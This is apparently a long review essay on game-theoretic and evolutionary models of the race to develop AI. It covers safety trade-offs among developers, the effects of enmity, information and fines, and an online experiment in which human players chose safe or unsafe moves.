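In one version, commentators investigate developers. With the sales income and safety cost used by Alalawi and colleagues, a safe developer earns 3.5 when users receive accurate advice, and an unsafe one earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. If commentators guess and no regulator steps in, the safe developer earns 1.5 and the unsafe one 2. Accurate reporting can therefore replace formal regulation in this model, and regulators stop enforcing, which leaves no backup if the reporting later deteriorates.

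In the other version, commentators investigate regulators and so supply the reputations that discerning users rely on. Enforcement is still necessary. This version seems more robust where regulators are affordable, but it shares the problem that enforcement is not worthwhile when it is very costly.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves out regulators. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free source that is right half the time, or pay for a better one. Safe development collapses if the better source is too inaccurate, or if news or safety costs too much. The more an investigation costs, the more accurate it has to be.

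The payoffs suggest that it is easier for a paid source to be accurate enough than to keep its readers. If a sale is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs 0.5 and every user follows the source, developers gain from being safe once the source is right more than 56 per cent of the time. If a safe product is worth 4 to a user, an unsafe one loses the user 5, and a source that is right 90 per cent of the time costs 0.5, paying for the source beats adopting every product only while more than about 18 per cent of products are unsafe. Demand for investigation therefore falls as the market becomes safer.

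The paper gives real cases in which publicity changed companies' behaviour. For example, after the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. Skipped safety tests leave less evidence than a contract, which a former employee can show to a reporter.

### What is left of the race

Of these models, only the regulatory market model keeps the speed advantage, the prize and the disaster probability, though it omits market income. The models with users omit those three features as well. Developers have no rivals to outrun, sales replace the prize, and the danger becomes a loss to the user. These changes correct one weakness of the original race model, in which only developers had payoffs, but they also make developers much easier to deter. In the game of Alalawi and colleagues, an unsafe developer saves 0.5 and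 can lose 1.5. In the short race at p_r = 0.6, playing UNSAFE gains about 10 per round against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one, so a penalty of 1.5 would hardly matter. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. Their findings fit an established market better than a contest to dominate a new one.

Users could still matter in a short race if their refusal to buy took the prize away, as an approval body could by refusing permission to deploy. That is conceivable for a medical product or a self-driving car, but harder to imagine for a system whose owner can profit without selling it to the public.

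The March 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* makes two criticisms of existing models. It argues that they concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races, although open and proprietary AI systems may continue to coexist, with different specialities and prices. It also argues that they lack social context, including users' trust and the effect of public scandals on developers. The models in this section partly address the second criticism, but most do so by leaving out the race. None of them yet combines racing developers, wary users and self-interested regulators in one game.

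For the short-race results, the more serious criticism is the one about winner-takes-all races, because that rule creates the gap between what spreads and what is best for the group. The review discusses when sharing profits would reduce competitive pressure, and mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to share extraordinary AI profits more broadly. The short-race formulas suggest that sharing slows the race only if the loser receives part of the prize. If every winner gave the same fraction to the public, which may be fairer, safe and unsafe winners would lose in proportion and the thresholds would not change. If the winner instead gave a quarter of the prize to its rival, the selection threshold at s = 1.5 would fall from 0.78 to 0.67, and with an equal split it would fall to 0.33.

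### A million-dollar fine in a short race

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

A developer that pays such a fine still keeps the prize. Suppose the prize were worth only $500 million, one year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and every unsafe developer paid the full $1 million. In the short race at s = 1.5, the selection threshold would fall from 0.778 to 0.775. To lower it to 0.33, where mutual safety becomes better for the developers, the fine would have to equal a third of the prize, or about $167 million. If only one violation in ten were discovered, the fine would have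 to be more than three times the prize, which a company might be unable to pay. Required approval before release would work better in the model, for the reason given earlier.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the Act, because its duties, as described, concern disclosure. Published frameworks and incident reports could make it easier for users and journalists to check on developers, and could help a government see which auditors had missed something. But these benefits depend on honest reporting, which the size of the fine also affects. A developer that expected to lose the prize if it reported an incident would do better to stay silent and risk the $1 million fine.

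## Race models with calculating players

The developers in the models so far copy strategies that have worked well for others. Economists and political scientists more often assume that each developer knows the rules of the race, foresees how its rivals will choose and picks its best reply, and so they predict a Nash equilibrium. Such models suit a race that happens only once, because the players need no earlier races to learn from, but the players must know the odds, including those of a disaster that has never happened.

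### Capability, safety and enmity

The best-known model of this kind is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out to improve on in 2019. It describes n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

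A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

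Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the strongest leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ. Letting the leader win earns it (1 − e) × s. It therefore holds back as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ/e

If Δ is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Two equally capable teams take no precautions, so disaster is certain.

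If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk, since they would rarely win otherwise. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

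The formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that enmity between teams always increases the danger and that the race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. When all capabilities are known, this happens because the leader's average lead over the second team, μ/(n + 1), shrinks as the number of teams n grows. With μ = 2, the average lead is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

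Extra teams reduce the risk, rather than raise it, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team seldom beats four others. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Full information, usually riskier than private information, can be safer when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent with full information and 78 per cent with private information.

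At e = 1, the incentives are close to those of a short evolutionary race. A loser gets nothing whether the winner succeeds or fails, so it doesn't matter to the loser that the disaster is shared. Unlike in that race, finishing early has no value in itself, so complete safety is always best for the teams as a group and there is no innovation zone.

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

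1/(1 + exp(−m × k))

This is the same curve that the evolutionary models use for copying. Here m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 20, and as m grows without limit the race becomes the original one. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners has more effect on who wins.

Decisiveness also affects whether openness is dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or abandon their precautions if they find they are close. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At the extreme, openness adds little danger, since the original formulas give about 49 per cent for both public and private knowledge.

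Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while it had 40 itself. The case fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because nobody measured m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to do.

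In a variant of the model, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, as it would if both states ran risky tests during the race. Each state then gains less from its own caution, so it is less cautious. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is total, having the loser contribute equally to the risk can halve the safety level that both choose.

### Laggards, and safety research that backfires

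In those two models, each team chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

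A state that has fallen behind gambles on the most powerful version of its AI if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, because waiting would probably mean losing. If it then catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger falls. But if enmity is moderate or the state is too weak to win even by gambling, it holds back, and the danger rises as it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. No strategy in the basic evolutionary race can respond this way, since even a Conditionally Safe developer reacts only to its rival's last move, not to who is ahead.

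The second main result is that safety research can increase the risk a state runs. Suppose a state uses a weaker version of a technology with a 1 per cent risk of disaster because the strongest version carries a 20 per cent risk. If research reduces the 20 per cent risk to 15 per cent, the state may switch to the strongest version, raising its risk from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. This doesn't happen if the improvement is large enough, or if states would deploy the technology at full power anyway. Both main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, so they don't depend on the assumption that most distinguishes these models from the evolutionary ones.

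### Does a larger field make the race more dangerous?

The evolutionary model and, in most cases, *Racing to the Precipice* predict more unsafe work when more teams compete. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for any number of teams above two. In its model, each of N players decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player passes an unknown limit, all suffer a catastrophe. A player's chance of winning is its power raised to an exponent α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players.

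Only the least careful player affects the risk. Anyone more careful than that gives up some chance of winning and makes nobody safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level, however much they differ in how badly they want to win. The keenest player determines how much restraint can last. If a catastrophe costs 1, winning is worth π to that player, and risk rises in proportion to power, the lowest probability of catastrophe that can last is

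1/(1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ))

The next table applies the formula to π = 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Even in the top left case, each player loses 0.02 on average, whereas each would gain 0.05 if both were completely cautious. Extra players reduce the risk because a little more power is then less likely to change who wins, while each player still loses at least 1 in a catastrophe. This result also depends on a single limit applying to everyone, so that five equally powerful systems are no more dangerous than one. If each project could fail independently, every new player would add its own chance of disaster, which could reverse the result.

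In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, more competition does increase the danger. Firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, and speed improves a firm's chance of building general AI first. When more firms compete, resources shift toward speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it does.

UChicago Harris (2026) explains why firms in this model may race even when general AI has a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose winning is worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs everyone 3, and its probability is 0.3. Winning for certain is then worth 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. But if a rival will go ahead anyway, staying out is worth −0.9, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth 0.35 − 0.9, or −0.55. The firm therefore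 joins, even though it would prefer that nobody raced. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

In the same model, if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer pace, its competitors slow down too. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that acting alone achieves less. In its main calculations, rivals slow only part of the way when one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all, and different assumptions about the prize can weaken even that response.

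### Whether a worse catastrophe slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that players would not necessarily stop racing even if the danger became very large. If a catastrophe would strike every player no matter who deployed first, a player that expects its rival to deploy faces the same loss whether or not it deploys too. The size of the loss therefore doesn't affect its decision, which depends only on the advantage of being first.

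*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this depends on whether stopping can influence the rival. In its model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Only further progress by the more advanced firm can cause a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built.

Suppose a firm expects its rival to stop now. Continuing for a moment longer raises all the firm's future profits at a rate of, say, 20 per cent a year, but also exposes them to the risk of disaster. The firm gains from continuing while the rate of disaster is below 20 per cent a year, and stops once the rate is higher. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

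The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In a version where both firms would prefer to stop immediately, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, while at intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

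Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back a product to learn from a rival's experience with its own product. Firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike.

None of these results shows how fast the actual race is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists. When they compete, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it takes 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the paper sets the strength of competition so that its laboratories race at that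 speed. The calculation therefore shows how much the laboratories might gain by coordinating if the scenario were right, but it is not evidence that they race that fast.

### Where the models differ

| Model | Is safety a switch or a dial? | Who bears a disaster? | Do players know their position? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Switch in each round | The unsafe developer | They see at most the rival's last move | Share of time in each state |
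| Armstrong and colleagues | Dial | All teams | Three versions, from nothing to everything | Equilibrium |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Dial | Both states | The same three versions | Equilibrium |
| Stafford and colleagues | A few versions of the technology | Both states, or one in an extension | Yes | Equilibrium with the least risk |
| Polborn | Dial | All players | Nobody starts ahead | Equilibria, from best to worst |
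| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Dial, as a division of resources | Everyone | They choose once, in advance | Equilibrium |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Choice of when to stop | Both firms | Yes, at once or after a delay | Range of equilibria |

Some of the disagreements have nothing to do with whether players imitate or calculate. For example, some models let developers choose only between safe and unsafe, while others let them choose any level of safety. Mutual safety can be an equilibrium of the basic short race only because no strategy in it cuts corners slightly. When two equal teams can choose any level of safety, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, they keep undercutting each other until they have no safety at all. Imitators with the same choice would do likewise, since the slightly less careful developer would earn more and others would copy it.

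In both approaches, a race is dangerous when a slight lead is likely to bring a large reward, because developers then gain from unsafe work. Modellers express this condition as a prize that only the winner gets, as decisiveness m or as the exponent α.

### What imitation adds

In the basic short race, players who copy and players who calculate can behave differently only when the probability of disaster is between 0.67 and 0.99. The game has two equilibria in that range, so a theory of calculating players needs a further reason to expect one rather than the other.

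When a race has two equilibria, modellers often choose the better one. Stafford and colleagues study the equilibrium with the least risk, and Polborn notes an argument that players would naturally coordinate on the best. In the short race at a disaster probability of 0.7, this approach would predict SAFE, which gives each developer a payoff of 51 rather than 23. Imitation predicts UNSAFE, because a developer that tries safety among unsafe rivals loses the prize, so nobody copies it. The evolutionary model therefore suggests why an industry might remain stuck in an outcome that all its members dislike.

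The evolutionary approach also allows for mistakes, so it predicts how much of the time each outcome occurs instead of a single outcome. But the modellers choose how much error to allow by setting the selection strength, and they have no data on how firms copy one another.

These advantages depend on having many developers and many races. With only two developers, the imitation rule favours UNSAFE almost everywhere, because a safe developer can compare itself only with its unsafe rival, which earns more on average up to a disaster probability of 0.996. The safe developer never sees two safe developers doing well. Two calculating players could work out the payoff from mutual safety without having seen it.

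Imitation also requires that some developers survive and that others have an accurate view of those that failed. At a disaster probability of 0.9, an Always Unsafe developer with a safe rival has an average payoff of 15 per round, but the one in ten that survives earns about 152. If companies copied only the survivors, UNSAFE would look three times as profitable as mutual safety. After a catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry, nobody would be left to learn. For a single race to general AI, the incentives that calculating players face are a better starting point than imitation.

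Evolutionary modellers can reply with their original complaint, that *Racing to the Precipice* left out how teams adapt over time. Armstrong and colleagues partly concede this in their defence of equilibrium. They suggest that teams might reach it by each reducing safety a little, then a little more as the others respond, which is adjustment rather than foresight. *Racing to Ruin* also shows how much results can depend on the assumption of perfect rationality, since the promise of an early stop weakens once firms doubt that their rivals are rational.

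Calculating players must also know quantities that nobody knows, such as the probability of a disaster. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, was willing to accept a risk of about three in a million that an atomic bomb would destroy the Earth, and went ahead when calculations put the risk slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Imitators need experience instead of such an estimate.

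Han and colleagues also address the shortage of experience, arguing that each smaller race on the way to a distant goal would produce a winner to copy. Laboratories do release one product after another, and they could carry their testing habits into the last and most dangerous race. But those habits would reflect the risks of the earlier products. A company that skips tests on ten products, each with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. If it saw none, it would enter the final race with a record that seemed to show the tests were unnecessary, and its rivals would have good reason to copy it.

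## An experiment with human players

In a July 2026 paper, Fernández Domingos and Han tested the short race on people who played it online for money. Players tended to answer a rival's UNSAFE move with one of their own. The data support this finding better than the one in the paper's title, which names falling behind as the cause of unsafe development. The evidence that falling behind matters in itself is weak, and the disaster probability affected behaviour far less than the evolutionary model predicts.

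### The game people played

The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. Each person read the rules, took a comprehension test and was then matched with one anonymous rival for a single race, each playing a technology company. A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so the average length was 5 + 1/0.2 − 1 = 9 rounds. The instructions wrongly gave the average as ten, which probably made no difference.

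A SAFE move took a player 1 step forward and an UNSAFE move 1.5 steps. Each round used the four payoffs from the original single-round table, where UNSAFE earns 1.4 more than SAFE whatever the rival does. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. After each round, players saw both moves, both positions, their earnings and the risk they had built up.

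Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen UNSAFE in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing these earnings.

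In all, 340 people completed the experiment. Another 27 failed the comprehension test five times, and most of the others who dropped out ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 people, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

### The maximum risk made little difference

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and people's attitudes to risk to influence their choices. The first prediction concerns a central claim of the short-race theory. Han and colleagues had used a probability of 60 per cent to illustrate a race in which UNSAFE takes over, and 90 per cent to illustrate one in which it dies out.

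Neither prediction held. Players chose UNSAFE 55.8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent risk and 56.4 per cent at 90 per cent risk (p = 0.84). The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the spread of the data makes a difference of more than about ten percentage points unlikely. At 90 per cent risk, a winner who had played UNSAFE 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

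The experimenters added the 10 per cent treatment after they saw that many players opened with UNSAFE and then reacted to their rival. In that group, UNSAFE play rose to 64 per cent. Simple comparisons with the other two groups are statistically significant, though in the main sample p is only slightly below 0.05 after correction for three comparisons.

Those comparisons treat the two players in a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. Regressions that account for the pairing and control for age, sex, nationality and risk attitude show no significant difference between any higher-risk group and the 10 per cent group.

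The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the game. The 60 per cent group played in June and July 2024, the 90 per cent group in August and October, and the 10 per cent group from November 2024 onward. South Africans made up 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group. Completion rates ranged from 66 per cent of recruits in the 10 per cent group to 81 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Controlling for nationality helps, but the groups were recruited months apart, so the comparison is still not randomised.

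To measure risk attitude, the experimenters had each player choose one of six coin-flip gambles before the race. The most cautious option paid 28 units on either flip, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict UNSAFE play in any regression. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which compares these players with language models, reports a correlation of −0.015 between risk attitude and UNSAFE play. But it finds that risk attitude varies between groups of players with different patterns of play, so attitude may affect how someone plays without changing how often they choose UNSAFE. A single gamble is a rough measure, and a better one might reveal a modest effect.

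### Answering the rival

The main positive findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. These analyses used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an UNSAFE choice change with the moves in the previous round, the distance between the players and other factors.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose UNSAFE. In the simplest regression that includes it, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing UNSAFE after the rival plays SAFE has a 70 per cent chance after the rival plays UNSAFE. The effect is highly significant in all four unplanned regressions that include the rival's move, and it fits long-standing findings from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many people use rules like tit-for-tat.

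The result of the planned regression is less clear. The regression gives each pair its own baseline tendency to play UNSAFE, and the player's own last move then becomes the strongest predictor. Players were less likely to choose UNSAFE if they had just done so. The rival's last move still has an effect in the same direction, but it is about a third as large and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Since partners met at random, a pair could become unusually unsafe partly because its members had influenced each other in earlier rounds. Giving each pair its own baseline may therefore remove some of the influence the regression is supposed to measure.

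Players who chose UNSAFE in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, but the effect was not statistically significant once the regression included the previous round's moves and the gap between the players. The experimenters call this pattern early momentum. It could equally reflect lasting differences between people, since someone inclined to play UNSAFE in round 1 would probably still be inclined to do so in round 6.

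These patterns leave most of the behaviour unexplained. *Humans Are More Diverse* fitted a machine-learning model to the human choices. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in the model's predictions, and the gap between the players carried 14 per cent. But the model was right only 54 per cent of the time when UNSAFE and SAFE choices counted equally, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper also repeated the original regression on the same data and obtained almost identical coefficients, which rules out a calculation error but does not show that new players would behave the same way.

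### Does falling behind lead to unsafe play?

The result in the paper's title depends on which regression is used. Two of the unplanned regressions assume that the gap between the players has the same effect whatever happened in the previous round. In both, players who were ahead were slightly *more* likely to choose UNSAFE, though not significantly so. Two others let the effect vary with the previous moves and produce the title's result, but it is significant in only one, with p just under 0.05. In the other, which leaves out the first-round choice, p is about 0.11. In the planned regression, p is 0.064.

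Even the significant result is narrower than the title suggests. In a regression of this kind, the main coefficient for race position applies only after a round in which both players chose SAFE. Adding the other published coefficients gives the effect after each of the other combinations of choices. The next table converts these effects into probabilities for a player who would choose UNSAFE half the time if the race were level.

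| Moves in the previous round | Chance of UNSAFE when one step behind | Chance of UNSAFE when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both SAFE | 57% | 43% |
| Only the rival UNSAFE | 52% | 48% |
| Only the player UNSAFE | 46% | 54% |
| Both UNSAFE | 45% | 55% |

After playing SAFE, players who were behind were more inclined than leaders to choose UNSAFE. After playing UNSAFE, the estimates suggest that leaders were more inclined to choose it again. The effect of being behind is clearest in rounds where both players chose SAFE, but these were a minority because players chose UNSAFE more than half the time.

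Race position is also hard to separate from past behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* raises this problem for races between language models, where an agent tends to become the leader by playing UNSAFE often. In the two-player race, the gap in steps is exactly half the difference between the players' numbers of UNSAFE moves, so a player is one step behind when the rival has played UNSAFE two more times. A player who responds to that gap may fear losing or may be retaliating for moves the rival made several rounds ago, and the data cannot distinguish these motives.

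People who like to play UNSAFE tend to be ahead, which makes leading look like a cause of unsafe play. This could also hide a tendency of other players to take risks when they fall behind. An experimenter could test whether position affects play by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

A third possible motive comes from the rules. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who was too far behind to catch up could choose UNSAFE without risk and earn 1.4 more in every round. Trailing players may sometimes have chosen UNSAFE to earn a little more from a race they had already lost. That motive would disappear if losers also faced the risk.

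Studies of other contests give mixed support. The closest parallel is a study of professionals competing for large rewards. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) found an inverted-U relationship between rank and risk-taking, in which competitors just behind the leaders took greater risks but risk-taking was lower among those further behind.

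Laboratory patent races, in which players pay to make progress toward an invention, give less evidence that players who are behind try to catch up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports an experiment that did vary the starting positions, and its players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind.

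Investment in a patent race costs money, so a follower with little hope of winning has a good reason to save it. In the AI race, UNSAFE moves earn the player more right away and also bring the prize closer. The results of the two kinds of experiment are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that players' response to falling behind depends on how much money they would have to give up to catch up.

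These results do not show that competition itself made people act less safely. Every player had a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment had no comparison group with less competitive pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce that pressure, but acknowledge that they did not vary it.

### What the payoffs favoured

The game differs from the 2020 model in three ways. Playing UNSAFE helps a player win but does not end the race sooner, payoffs are totals for the whole race rather than averages per round, and the exemption for losers is an explicit rule.

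The expected payoffs for the two unconditional strategies follow from the average of nine rounds. An Always Unsafe player faces the maximum risk, p.

| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6 × (1 − p) | (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68 × (1 − p) |

Three comparisons give the thresholds quoted earlier for this game:

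- Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones when 59 > 68 × (1 − p), or p > 0.13.
- A player with a safe rival does at least as well by staying safe when 59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.52. All-safe is then an equilibrium.
- A player with an unsafe rival does at least as well by staying unsafe when 68 × (1 − p) ≥ 5.4, or p ≤ 0.92. All-unsafe is then an equilibrium.

At 10 per cent risk, mutual UNSAFE play earned each player 61.2, slightly more than the 59 from mutual SAFE play. It earned each player only 27.2 at 60 per cent risk and 6.8 at 90 per cent. Both of these higher risks lie between 52 and 92 per cent, the range in which a player does best by matching a rival who always plays SAFE or always plays UNSAFE. A pair at 90 per cent risk could therefore have been stuck in mutual UNSAFE play even though both players would have earned almost nine times as much from mutual SAFE play.

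The size of the speed advantage hardly matters in this game. If an UNSAFE move were worth 1.1 steps instead of 1.5, an unsafe player would still beat a safe one every time, and the thresholds would be 0.13, 0.50 and 0.88. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to risk and to their rivals, but provides little evidence about the trade-off between speed and danger that defines the zones of the 2020 model.

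### A strategy that opens with UNSAFE

Many players did not fit any of the three original strategies, because they opened with UNSAFE and then adjusted to their rival. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a fourth, which plays UNSAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. They call it Conditionally Antisocial Safe, but *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the name Conditional Unsafe.

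That paper also sorted the human players into four groups by how they played. Half fell into a group that opened aggressively and reciprocated, and 39 per cent into one that started cautiously. Only 6 per cent belonged to a group whose play suggested catching up. The groups overlap a lot, so the shares are rough, but they give some support to the choice of the fourth strategy.

With the new strategy available, everyone playing Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium. A player who uses it against an Always Safe rival wins the whole prize with a single UNSAFE move, and in a nine-round race runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player earns an average of 109 at 10 per cent risk, 102 at 60 per cent and 97 at 90 per cent, while an Always Safe player in the same position would earn 59. The next table gives the payoffs for all four strategies at 90 per cent risk, calculated from the rules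 of the game.

| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe | Rival is Conditionally Safe | Rival is Conditional Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 12.2 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Conditionally Safe | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 22.4 |
| Conditional Unsafe | 97.4 | 6.8 | 46.6 | 6.8 |

A Conditionally Safe player is better protected because it responds to the opening move. When it meets a Conditional Unsafe player, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns playing UNSAFE. The Conditional Unsafe player does so first, which puts it half a step ahead after every odd round and level after every even one. It wins about 56 per cent of races and ties the rest, but it plays UNSAFE in at least half the rounds. At 90 per cent risk, it therefore earns 46.6, less than the 59 from playing SAFE throughout.

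The second column shows that, at this level of risk, a player does better by staying slightly behind an unsafe rival. Against Always Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player never wins the prize but keeps an average of 16.6 in market income with no danger of a setback. The winner has a 90 per cent chance of losing everything and expects only 11.8. A player who matched the rival from the start would tie and expect 6.8. Conditionally Safe is therefore the only equilibrium strategy at 90 per cent risk.

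This advantage exists because losing players are exempt from the risk. If they faced the same risk as winners, Conditionally Safe would have an expected payoff of only about 3.3 against an Always Unsafe rival, and all-unsafe would again be an equilibrium.

At 60 per cent risk, a player expects less from losing safely than from sharing the prize, and any pairing of the two strategies that open with UNSAFE is an equilibrium. Two players of either kind choose UNSAFE in every round and expect 27.2 each. A Conditionally Safe player who met a Conditional Unsafe one would expect 26.6, a difference worth only about a penny.

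### How well the evolutionary model fits

Fernández Domingos and Han put the four strategies into a population of 100 imitators and calculated how often the population would play UNSAFE in the long run. When selection is strong, Always Unsafe dominates at low risk. Conditional Unsafe takes over at a maximum risk of about 0.2, and Conditionally Safe at about 0.6.

The table compares the strong-selection predictions from *Humans Are More Diverse* with the players' average behaviour. The last column shows what the same model would predict if copying were completely random.

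| Maximum risk | UNSAFE play by people | Predicted with strong selection | Predicted with random copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% | 50% |

With random copying, the predicted share of UNSAFE play is 50 per cent at every level of risk because the four strategies form two pairs of opposites. Always Safe is paired with Always Unsafe, and Conditionally Safe with Conditional Unsafe, so UNSAFE play by one member of a pair is balanced by SAFE play from the other. This prediction ignores payoffs, yet in all three treatments it is much closer to the data than the prediction under strong selection.

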